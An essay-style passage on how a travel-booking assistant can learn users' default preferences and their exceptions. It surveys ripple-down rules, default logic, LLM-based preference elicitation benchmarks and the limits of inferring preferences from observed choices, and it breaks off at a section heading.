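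The method has a known flaw. Suppose Maya also has the default "trip: refundable ticket". A long trip by plane already breaks "trip: train", so it has rank 1 whether or not the ticket is refundable. The assistant therefore ignores refundability on every long flight, although Maya never told it to. Boutilier points to versions of the method that also count broken rules. A refundable flight breaks one rule and a non-refundable flight breaks two, so the assistant would again book the refundable one.

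### The best case and the usual case

"Default" can mean what someone likes best or what normally happens. Boutilier's logic separates the two meanings by ordering situations both from most to least preferred and from most to least normal. His "ideally B given A" statements use the preference ordering. "A ⇒ B" uses the normality ordering and means that B holds in the most normal situations where A holds.

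When people state preferences, they mix what they would like with what they expect. Boutilier imagines someone who wants an umbrella when it rains, but doesn't want one when driving to work. Read as statements about the best case, these imply that the person would ideally walk to work in the rain, because the best rainy day includes an umbrella and driving would rule one out. In fact the person would much rather drive, but usually can't, so they ask for the umbrella they expect to need.

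A badly worded question can cause the same confusion. Suppose the assistant asks Maya, "What do you normally take on a long trip?" She says the plane, because the night train she would rather take is usually full. If the assistant records the plane as her favourite, it will book a flight even when the night train has a free bed. If it asks for her favourite instead, she says the night train, and the assistant might treat this as the usual case and cancel her first hotel night before checking that she can get a bed. It would do better to ask, "If everything were available, what would you take?" and, separately, "What should I plan for if I can't check?"

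The same confusion affects Maya's two basic rules, "trip: train" and "long trip: plane". If they describe the best case, they imply that she prefers short trips, because the only situation with rank 0 in the table above is a short trip. (Boutilier derives a preference for dry weather from the umbrella rules in the same way.) This does no harm while Maya picks her own destinations, but if she asked the assistant for a holiday idea, it would always suggest somewhere close to home. If the rules describe the normal case, they imply only that most of her trips are short, which may well be true.

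Boutilier's method is to work out what is normally true given the known facts, then find the best action in that case. If the employer's meetings are usually nearby, the assistant assumes a short trip and takes the rail pass. This gives likelihood priority over preference and never trades one off against the other. Suppose 70% of the meetings are nearby. Maya would lose 10 points if she had only a rail pass for a distant meeting, and 2 if she had only a flight voucher for a nearby one. The rail pass has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and the voucher 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the voucher is the better default even though most meetings are nearby.

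A default doesn't have to depend on what is most probable. Antoniou's tutorial on default logic gives the example of courts, which presume that an accused person is innocent because the opposite assumption could lead to a disaster. This is a reason to ask Maya what the assistant should do when it doesn't know the distance, as well as what she likes or what usually happens.

The assistant also has to decide which facts to take as given. In another of Boutilier's examples, a robot preparing an office knows the thermostat is set high. If it considers only situations in which the thermostat is high, it will never turn the heating down. It should take as given only what it can't influence, such as the weather. Maya's assistant should therefore take the city of the meeting as given, but not a provisional booking that it can still cancel.

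### Ripple-down rules

The ripple-down rules method builds up defaults and exceptions from corrections. Paul Compton and his colleagues developed it in Sydney after years of maintaining a medical expert system. Pathologists use it to add comments to laboratory reports. Compton, Preston and colleagues (1996) describe how it works in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, it compares the new case with the stored case behind the rule responsible and lists the differences. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the condition for an exception. The program then attaches the exception to the old rule and stores the new case with it.

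Suppose Maya's assistant works this way and books a flight for a long work trip, alone, in winter. Maya changes it to the train. The stored case behind "long trip: plane" is her summer holiday with the children, which differs from the new trip in purpose, company and season. She picks the season, because snow often cancels flights. The assistant now has:

- trip: train (stored case: short work trip, alone, winter)
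  - except on long trips: plane (stored case: long holiday, with children, summer)
    - except in winter: train (stored case: long work trip, alone, winter)

The program checks each trip against the rules from the top down, continuing as long as an exception applies. A short winter trip never reaches the exception for winter, so Maya's correction can't affect it. The program also rejects any new rule that would change the conclusion for a stored case.

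That safeguard suits pathology better than preferences. If Maya now wants to take the train on all long trips with the children, the stored holiday flight conflicts with that rule, and the program would reject the rule. The assistant should first ask whether the flight still reflects what she wants, and remove the case if it doesn't.

The method asks for a difference between two cases because of an argument Compton and Jansen made in 1990. Compton writes in *Ripple Down Rules* that they argued experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in a way that depends on the context. This resembles the problem of invented reasons. Maya may be wrong about why she prefers the train in winter, but the exception affects only long winter trips, which limits the damage. Compton thinks the approach is even more important for systems that handle personal preferences.

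Unlike a pairwise check of rules, ripple-down rules never leave a case undecided. Each rule's position determines its priority, and that position depends on the order in which corrections were made. The program therefore gives a definite answer for a long trip with the children even if nobody has considered how the two circumstances interact.

Compton, Preston and colleagues add a warning for such cases. For each path through the rules, the program records every value that has occurred for each feature, and it flags a new case for checking if the case has a value not yet recorded on that path. So far, only the summer holiday with the children has ended at "long trip: plane". If Maya planned a long summer trip alone, the program would give a warning, because travelling alone would be a new value on that path.

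In an early test, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program flagged every case that needed a new rule, but gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In a larger study with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all, partly because the program checks each feature separately. After processing a long summer holiday with the children and a long summer work trip alone, it gives no warning about a long summer work trip with the children, because each value has already appeared.

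### Repairing a ranked set of rules

*Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) describes a user model made up of facts, default rules and an explicit order of priority among the rules. The program tries a rule only after it has applied, or found it can't apply, each rule with higher priority.

In one example, a program plans a day for someone who wants to exercise. In the morning, the user can jog, go to the gym or read. In the afternoon, the user can jog, read or, if a friend has time, go for coffee. The user prefers jogging to the gym in the morning and never does the same activity twice in a day. This leaves three possible schedules: jog then read, gym then jog, and read then jog.

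Wolff and colleagues list ten ways in which the model can fail to match the user, each with a repair. Eight of them are:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wrong fact | The user can do an activity twice a day | Remove or replace the fact |
| wrong belief | The user can't go to the gym | Remove or add a default rule |
| wrong goal | The user plans to read every Saturday | Add the goal and the ways to achieve it |
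| wrong preference | The user prefers the gym to jogging in the morning | Reverse the order of the two rules |
| wrong circumstances | The friend has time for coffee | Add this as a fact |
| new circumstance | The user doesn't want to jog in the rain | Add a rule for rain and give it a priority |
| definite change | The user is too sick to exercise | Enter this as a fact, even if it overrides a goal |
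| possible change | The user asks whether jogging is avoidable | Add a schedule without jogging and keep the others |

The other two are goals and preferences that have changed since the program learned them. They need the same repairs as ones that were wrong from the start.

In the rain example, the program adds the rule "rain: no jogging" and gives it priority by placing it ahead of the jogging rules. This leaves only one schedule, the gym followed by reading. If the new rule came after the jogging rules, the program could plan a jog before checking for rain.

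The distinction between a definite and a possible change would be useful for Maya's assistant too. If she says "I can't fly this month," that excludes the plane regardless of the other rules. If she asks "Could I take the train this time?", she is only adding an option, and the assistant can still suggest the flight.

Wolff and colleagues assume that the program has already learned from talking to the user which of the ten problems it is facing, which may be the hardest part. Someone who says "I'd rather go to the gym" may have a new preference, a sore knee or a wet street outside. Wolff and colleagues didn't test the model with users, and they leave open how to put a new rule in the right place. In an earlier research plan, Wolff also warns that if users freely add and remove rules, the program may have nothing left to suggest. For example, on a rainy day when the gym is closed, the user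 can't exercise without breaking the rule about rain. Wolff proposes that the program ask the user when it finds such a gap or a conflict.

### Growing rule sets and numerical weights

A default with a few exceptions is much shorter than a full table. The three rules in Maya's ripple-down list replace 16 rows. But if her choice changed with almost every circumstance, she would need so many exceptions that a default would save little.

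Pathology laboratories have built large sets of exceptions. PEIRS, used at a Sydney hospital from 1991 to 1995, reached about 2,000 rules, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. Experts added about 200 of them before the system went into routine use. In another laboratory, a set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in later years. Each rule took a minute or two, because the pathologist had already noticed what was wrong. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) report that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while interpreting six million cases, or about one rule for every 375 cases. Compton owns a small share of the company that sells the software.

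Compton, Preston and colleagues cite simulations in which rules added in the order of the corrections were at least as compact and accurate as rules that a learning program derived from all the data at once.

An assistant can also do without defaults and give each circumstance a weight. Suppose it scores the plane against the train as

score = −2 + 5 (if the trip is long) − 4 (if the children come)

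and books the plane when the score is above zero. A short trip alone scores −2, so it books the train. A long trip alone scores 3, so it books the plane. A long trip with the children scores −1, so it books the train without needing a separate rule about priority. Weights also handle an unknown distance. If there is a 30% chance that the trip is long and Maya travels alone, the expected score is −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, which favours the train.

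But the assistant has to learn these numbers. If the weight for the children were −2 instead of −4, the long trip with them would score 1, and the assistant would book a flight. The assistant can notice this and ask only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about the weights instead of storing a single number for each. Boutilier adds that calibrating numerical values requires questions about acceptable exchanges between outcomes and lotteries, which users may find hard to answer.

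Simple sums also can't represent some exceptions. Susan, for example, prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers match and a white one if they differ. Let b be the score for a red shirt when both are black, x the change when the jacket is white, and y the change when the trousers are white. She prefers red when the colours match, so b > 0 and b + x + y > 0, which add up to 2b + x + y > 0. She prefers white when they differ, so b + x < 0 and b + y < 0, which add up to 2b + x + y < 0. No weights can satisfy both. A default of red with one exception for each mismatched pair describes her preferences exactly. An extra weight for the combination of jacket and trousers would also work, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

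The two approaches can work together. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, attach a numerical strength to each desire but let more specific desires override general ones. Compton's home page describes a looser combination, in which another program's answer is the default and ripple-down rules override it in cases where an expert has found it to be wrong. Researchers have used this to detect duplicate invoices and to assess credit risk. Maya's assistant could likewise book trips using its weights and store her corrections as exceptions. If she keeps correcting trips that have little in common, the weights are probably wrong, and the assistant should relearn them before adding more exceptions.

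## How language-model assistants ask about preferences and apply them

Until now, Maya's assistant could ask only about circumstances someone had already listed, which were purpose, distance, company and season. It had no question about the airline voucher that might have been her real reason for flying. A language model doesn't need a list, so it can ask Maya whether she collects air miles or gets travel sick. If she answers, "I only flew because my voucher was about to expire", it can infer that the flight shows little about how she'll want to travel next time.

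A model that simply writes questions can't measure which one is most useful, because it has neither the hypotheses nor the probabilities needed to calculate information gain. Instructing it to ask the most informative question doesn't make it do that calculation.

### Letting the model choose its own questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, rely on that instruction alone. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), uses two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the transcript of questions and answers so far, with an instruction to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. The user replies in their own words, and the exchange is added to the transcript, which is the method's only model of the user's preferences. After five minutes, GPT-4 receives the second prompt, which contains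 the transcript and a new case, and estimates how likely the user is to say yes to it.

The experiment had 388 participants, who each used one method on one of three tasks:

- *Articles.* Which of 16 articles would they like to read?
- *Stealing bread.* In which of 28 situations is it acceptable to steal a loaf?
- *Email addresses.* Which of 54 strings look like valid addresses?

GPT-4 asked one group of participants open questions, asked a second group yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. In the article task, two further groups judged real articles, which a program picked either at random or from each of 15 clusters in turn.

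The score measured how much the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers increased, tracked throughout the five minutes so that early progress counted for more. Open questions did significantly better than every alternative to GATE for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for bread. The differences at the end of the five minutes were smaller and not always significant, so the advantage came in large part from learning preferences faster.

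Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description. They also overestimated how well their descriptions covered their preferences. People who had described their reading tastes rated this coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

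The bread task is closest to Maya's problem, because many people start from a default (don't steal) and add exceptions. It is also the task where questions had no clear advantage over a written paragraph. One moral question is too little evidence to tell whether language models are good at finding exceptions.

The study also does not show that GPT-4 chooses better questions than a method that calculates information gain. The clustering method picks articles for variety instead, and the people using it could only judge ready-made articles.

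A model that doesn't calculate information gain can also get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues tried the open model Mixtral, it was still asking one user about post-apocalyptic fiction more than ten messages after the user mentioned liking it. The user asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked how running might prepare people for emergencies. A program that tracked information gain would have dropped the topic after a few uninformative answers.

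Free-form answers can also mislead the model that reads them. One participant answered "no" when asked whether an email address should contain a dot after the @ sign. GPT-4o then predicted that this person would reject an ordinary .edu address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted from the same transcript that they would accept it. An explicit response model would have allowed for the chance that the answer was a slip or a misunderstanding.

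### Suggesting reasons to the user

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a personal reward model, which is a program that judges an agent's behaviour by one person's standards. Their system works in four steps:

1. It sorts recordings of the agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical one from each. The user judges each recording and explains why.
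2. A language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider. If this changes the user's mind, they go back and revise their judgments.
3. The model predicts how the user would judge some new recordings, and asks about the one where its prediction is least certain.
4. The model uses the whole conversation to judge any further behaviour.

The third step involves calculating the model's uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the model gives to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The uncertainty is 0.9 for a prediction of 55% against 45%, and 0.2 for 90% against 10%. Unlike information gain, this score doesn't subtract the user's hesitation.

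Blair and colleagues ran two studies with GPT-3.5. In the first, 21 people taught the system what "respectful" behaviour means in a small game, where agents with neighbouring orchards collect apples and rubbish. In the second, nine people taught it what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. All 30 then labelled 50 cases each, which provided the test data:

| Method | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, car |
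| --- | --- | --- |
| reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| similar examples and explanations, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue needed only four labeled examples per person in the first study and six in the second. Pooling everyone's labels failed for respect, because people meant different things by the word, but worked for the car, where they agreed more.

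Comparing the methods by number of examples favours the dialogue, though, because it ignores how long conversations take. In the car study, the average dialogue took over 18 minutes, while labelling all 50 cases took about 12. At that pace, a participant could provide the network's 30 labels in about seven minutes and get much better predictions than from the dialogue. For respect, the dialogue took about 16 minutes and 30 labels would take about eight, but the dialogue's predictions were nine percentage points better.

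Some of the gain may also come from the dialogue changing people's preferences. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The reflective system had a record of those changes, which the version without dialogue lacked.

The conversations show that people naturally bring up exceptions when they explain themselves. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and most combined them through conditional rules and priorities. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features.

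### Combining a language model with Bayesian updating

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, let a language model interpret what users say and leave the updating to Bayes' rule. Their main example is a route planner that scores each route as a weighted sum of ten concepts, such as safety, scenery and speed. Suppose a user says they are taking the family for a weekend drive and are in no hurry. The language model translates this into several plausible sets of weights, and the program gives a higher prior probability to weights close to those. The user then compares pairs of routes and can explain each choice. The two kinds of evidence combine as

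P(weights | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | weights) · P(weights | words)

The first factor on the right comes from the Bradley-Terry model and the second from the language model.

To choose a question, the program scores the possible pairs of routes. The language model then goes through the ten highest-scoring pairs and picks the first one it predicts the user can answer, based on which earlier questions the user found difficult.

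The score is the variation ratio, which Mahmud and colleagues calculate by taking the probability of the less likely answer under each hypothesis, then averaging over the hypotheses. Like volume removal, this score can rank questions that are hard to answer above informative ones. With a fixed error rate of 10%, every question with a clear right answer scores 0.1, however informative the answer would be.

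The results fit this explanation. Simulated users could answer about 64% of randomly chosen route comparisons, but only 43% of those that the score ranked highest. The language model's check raised this to 58%, so it mostly reversed the drop caused by the score. The framework also works with other scores, so a developer could replace the variation ratio with information gain.

The language model's prior was more clearly useful. After five comparisons, the Bayesian method without language predicted 79% of the simulated users' choices between routes. Adding a small language model raised this to 85%, and using GPT-4o instead raised it to 88%. The advantage shrank as users answered more comparisons.

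However, a bad prior can do harm. In a household-robot task, GPT-4o-mini sometimes inferred badly wrong weights. The robot's behaviour was then on average 3.90 worse for the user than the best behaviour, compared with 1.40 worse for the method without language.

All the users in these tests were simulated. MAPLE also allows less freedom than open questions do, because its experiments use a fixed list of concepts. If Maya mentions her voucher and the list has no concept for it, MAPLE has no weight to adjust. Mahmud and colleagues suggest ways to add concepts but leave them for later work.

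### Turning the conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which turns the user's answers into a numbered list of rules in plain English. Maya would find these rules easier to check than a long transcript or a list of weights.

CLIPR starts with examples of requests and possible actions, but no information about which action the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions and asks about one that the conversation hasn't covered yet. If the options are iced tea, hot coffee and cola, it might ask about temperature first and sweetness next. This is a crude substitute for calculating the value of information, since it directs questions towards differences that could affect a decision. The model stops when it reaches a limit on questions or judges that it knows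 enough. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold".

After that, the user accepts or corrects each decision, and the program tracks its accuracy in batches. It may ask another question when accuracy falls more than a set number of standard deviations below its average. For example, if the average is 84%, the standard deviation is 6 points and the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy has to fall below 75%. The program adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions.

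This check is looser than the one in ripple-down rules, which protects every stored case. CLIPR compares totals, so a revision can pass even if it breaks one exception, as long as it fixes another case. CLIPR also handles rare exceptions poorly. If Maya takes one long winter trip a year, getting that trip wrong hardly affects the average, and the program may never ask about it.

In tests with simulated users and four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action more often than GATE on all three datasets (83% to 64%, 48% to 34% and 67% to 60%). Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute the difference to CLIPR's explicit rules. But CLIPR could also revise its rules after a run of errors, which GATE couldn't, so having explicit rules may not explain the whole difference.

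They also had 30 people try CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, a method that learns from continual corrections. Each person used all three in random order:

| Kitchen decisions | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 similar to the training examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 in new contexts or with new objects | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE was significant only in the first row. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences.

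The study used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, so the accuracy figures measure how well each method retained and applied known preferences. They are weaker evidence of whether a method could uncover preferences someone had never put into words. CLIPR also assumes stable preferences, and Hyk and Saisubramanian leave complex conditional preferences to future work.

### Learning which preference belongs to which circumstance

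Once an assistant has heard several preferences, it has to work out which one applies to a new request. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this from past conversations. One of its simulated users is a researcher who wants papers to emphasize classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The model receives eight earlier conversations in which the user gradually reveals such preferences by criticizing its drafts. It then has to infer what the user wants from a new request that mentions one of the circumstances. A language model wrote most of the 756 conversation histories. People checked them, and the researchers revised about 9%.

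Kim and colleagues score an answer by dividing the true and inferred preferences into separate requirements. Precision is the share of inferred requirements that are correct, and recall is the share of true requirements that the model found. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 49% precision and 65% recall. Given only the relevant conversations, it reached 70% and 85%, so a large part of the difficulty was telling which conversations were relevant. Among 50 poor answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

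Most models did better when a user had changed their mind about one circumstance than when the user had opposite preferences in two circumstances. Kim and colleagues found that the models did better when the relevant conversations came last, which suggests that they rely too heavily on recent ones. This helps when a user has changed their mind, but it can also lead a model to treat an exception as the new default. For example, an assistant might book Maya a flight for a short work trip just because she recently flew on holiday.

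These models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well score higher. But the study also found that seven of the ten models scored above 9 out of 10 for following a preference when given the right one directly. Following stated preferences this readily becomes a problem when a preference shouldn't apply.

### Setting a preference aside

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants can tell when a stored preference should guide an answer. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the preference and the user's request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who likes extremely spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In one situation, nobody else is sharing the user's bowl. In the other, the person sharing it has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still likes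 spicy food in the second situation, but the order should be milder.

In the multiple-choice version, eight models picked one of four prepared replies for each situation. In the free-response version, they wrote their own answers, and another language model judged whether each answer used the preference and suited the situation. A pair of answers counts as a success only if the first uses the preference, the second doesn't, and both suit their situations.

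| Model | Multiple choice, both right | Free answers, both right | Free answers, preference used in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
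| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The figures for free answers leave out pairs in which either answer hedged by offering options, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company", without settling on one. Such an answer would be useful if the assistant didn't know the situation, but here the user had already described it. Removing these pairs and invalid outputs left between 1,011 and 1,153 pairs for each model. The missing pairs can't explain the low scores, because even if every one counted as a success, no model would get more than about 29% of the 1,227 pairs right.

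Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which explains that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation. In the multiple-choice version, all eight models then chose the preference less often when it didn't apply. Claude Opus 5's rate of this error fell from 11.5% to 3.6%. But seven of the eight also used the preference less often when it did apply, and Claude Opus 5's rate of correct use fell from 76.4% to 67.6%.

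Lu and colleagues report free-answer results for five models, on which the stricter prompt had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra improved most. With the stricter prompt, it used the preference in both situations in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%, and got both answers right in 26.8%, up from 17.9%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse on both measures.

Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, but has just enough credit for a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 picked ordinary filter coffee in the multiple-choice version, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and walking to another café later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but someone that particular about coffee might welcome the advice.

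The intended labels seem mostly sound. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 200 pairs. The researchers had already revised 107 of these, and both annotators confirmed the original labels for the other 93. But nobody compared the automatic scores for free-form answers with human judgments, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Would asking about exceptions help?

The models in PairPref receive a preference with no indication of when it applies, and they can't ask. An assistant that hears "I like my food extremely spicy" could reply, "Even when you're sharing?" and store the answer with the preference. CUPID doesn't test such questions either, since its models only read past conversations. The experiments with GATE, MAPLE and CLIPR do let a system ask questions, but they don't measure whether asking the user which situations a preference covers stops the system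 from applying it where it doesn't fit.

A direct test could run each PairPref situation in three versions, giving the model the preference alone, the preference with the answer to a question it asked, or the preference with a correct statement of its exceptions. The third version would show how much a perfect answer could help. The test should also penalize each question, or a model could do well by asking the user about every stored preference.

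Asking would probably solve only part of the problem. Lu and colleagues looked separately at the pairs for which a model had chosen the right prepared reply in both situations. When the model wrote its own answers, it still used the preference in both situations in 72% to 92% of these pairs, depending on the model. The prepared replies may have helped by showing the models an alternative, but the models evidently had enough information to recognize many of the exceptions and didn't act on it in their own answers.

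Deciding in a separate step whether a preference applies may therefore help more. In another test, a classifier made this decision from the preference, the request and the situation. It applied the preference in 87.9% of the situations where it should have and 25.2% of those where it shouldn't have. Lu and colleagues suggest making this decision before writing the answer, but they haven't tested whether the answers would then follow it.

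Maya's assistant could go further and hide preferences that don't apply. An ordinary program would pick the most specific rule for the trip, such as "long trip: plane", and pass only that rule to the language model. PairPref provides some evidence for this approach. With stored memories present, the six models tested scored between 65 and 84 out of 100 for using the preference where it didn't belong. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the scores fell to between 7 and 16.

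That works only for exceptions the assistant has already recorded. If Maya has never mentioned travelling with a friend who is afraid of flying, no stored rule covers that case. The language model would have to infer that the friend might affect Maya's choice and ask Maya before booking.

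## Asking questions compared with learning from observed choices

An assistant that never asked questions would learn about Maya's nervous friend only after a trip with that friend appeared in her bookings. Learning from observed choices is still attractive because it takes no extra effort from her. Maya books trips anyway, she pays for every ticket and has to sit on the train she picks, and she will keep making new bookings for as long as she travels.

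But most bookings come from a few common situations. Suppose Maya takes 40 trips a year, and each has a 2% chance of being a long work trip, alone, in winter. The chance that a whole year passes without one is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. In the same year, the assistant might observe 25 short work trips, although the first few would be enough to learn her preferences there. Bookings also depend on what is available. If the night train is always full, Maya never books it, however much she likes it. Koriche and Zanuttini's theorem also shows that a program that learns only from its mistakes can need to make an impractical number of them.

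More bookings would eventually fill some of these gaps. A second problem is that very different preferences can lead to the same bookings, and more bookings wouldn't help with that.

### The same bookings fit opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns R into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

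Suppose the observer has watched for so long that it can predict everything the person will ever do. It still can't work out R. Take any reward function at all and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the observed behaviour. The pair fits perfectly. For Maya, the possible explanations include these:

| What Maya wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| comfort on short trips, speed on long ones | well, most of the time |
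| nothing in particular | by fixed habit |
| to do exactly what she does | perfectly |
| to avoid exactly what she does | as badly as possible |

All four predict the same bookings on every future trip, so her bookings can never show which one is true. But the right way to help her depends on which it is. If the last one were true, the assistant should cancel her trains and book flights.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner p and the reward function R. Applying p to R yields the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour itself. The last three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. The sensible explanation also has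 an opposite that is about as simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs.

The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of Maya's biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short to write.

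Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject the fourth explanation by using shared assumptions about what others want and how well they choose, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Assuming that Maya usually gets roughly what she wants is enough to rule out the fourth explanation, but it helps much less with milder ambiguities, which I expect to matter more to an assistant. Suppose Maya always books the night before and pays 60 euros extra. She may value the freedom to change her plans, or she may put off booking and regret the price. The assistant should wait in the first case and book early in the second.

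### Whether answers escape the problem

The assistant could ask Maya whether she books late on purpose, but strictly speaking this doesn't get around the argument, because answering is behaviour too. Her planner covers what she says as well as what she books, and a planner that makes her misreport everything would fit her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

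The essay *Normative assumptions* extends the objection to programs trained to detect lies and biased answers. People would have to label the training examples, and those labels are also answers.

The essay still favours using answers, together with assumptions about what matters to people. It considers three situations in which someone offers more money for the same product. In the first, the buyer has just heard a high but irrelevant number; in the second, the seller has complimented the buyer; in the third, the compliment and the purchase are broadcast to the world. The essay classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same each time, so the classification depends on whether the circumstance is something a person could reasonably care about. Maurice and Herb raised the same issue about which differences belong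 in the description of an outcome. That issue can't be settled from Maya's bookings, but she can say which circumstances she thinks should count.

Learning from bookings assumes that Maya chooses well, while learning from answers assumes that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly. These assumptions tend to fail in different situations, so it helps to have both kinds of evidence. If Maya says she hates paying extra for late tickets, the assistant has a reason to doubt that her late bookings show what she wants.

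A question can also reveal how someone reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be going by his confidence, which suggests he has the better cards. These aims are opposites, but calling makes sense under both. Knowing her reasoning would show which aim she has. The assistant can get a rough view of Maya's reasoning by asking how she picked a flight, as long as she doesn't invent the reasoning afterwards.

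### Modelling the mistake

A program that only observes can assume that people make specific kinds of mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model false beliefs and temptation. For temptation they use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps in the future by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. Someone who discounts like this plans to wait for the larger amount, then takes the smaller one when it becomes available.

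Their main example is a person walking to lunch. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 15 to this person and a doughnut shop 10, with the shop two steps away and the café three. At the start, the café counts as 15/4 = 3.75 and the shop as 10/3 = 3.33, so the person sets off for the café. The route passes the shop, and at its door the shop counts as 10 and the café, one step further on, as 7.5, so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call this person naive. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

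Their program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rates and noise. If someone heads for the café but turns into the doughnut shop, the program infers that either the choice was very noisy or the person is naive. If the person is naive, the café must be worth more to them than the doughnuts, but not by enough to overcome the temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with human judgements in three experiments:

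- *Known facts.* 120 people rated explanations of the two routes, after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it.
- *Possible false beliefs.* 71 people explained one of the routes in their own words, without knowing what the walker believed. For both routes, the program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation.
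- *Several trips.* 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. A program without discounting infers a preference for doughnuts.

The last result has a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The experiments show only that the program's inferences resemble people's, because an invented walker has no real preferences to check them against.

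This approach could explain some of the conflicts in Maya's choices without asking her anything. Suppose she reserves the night train weeks ahead, then switches to a flight the evening before. Temptation could explain both choices without any change in her values, and would suggest that the earlier choice is closer to what she wants overall. But she might make the same two bookings if a meeting had been moved to an earlier hour, and asking her one question would distinguish the two explanations.

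A person's bias can make their choices more informative, but only to an observer who knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

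### Learning the bias from data

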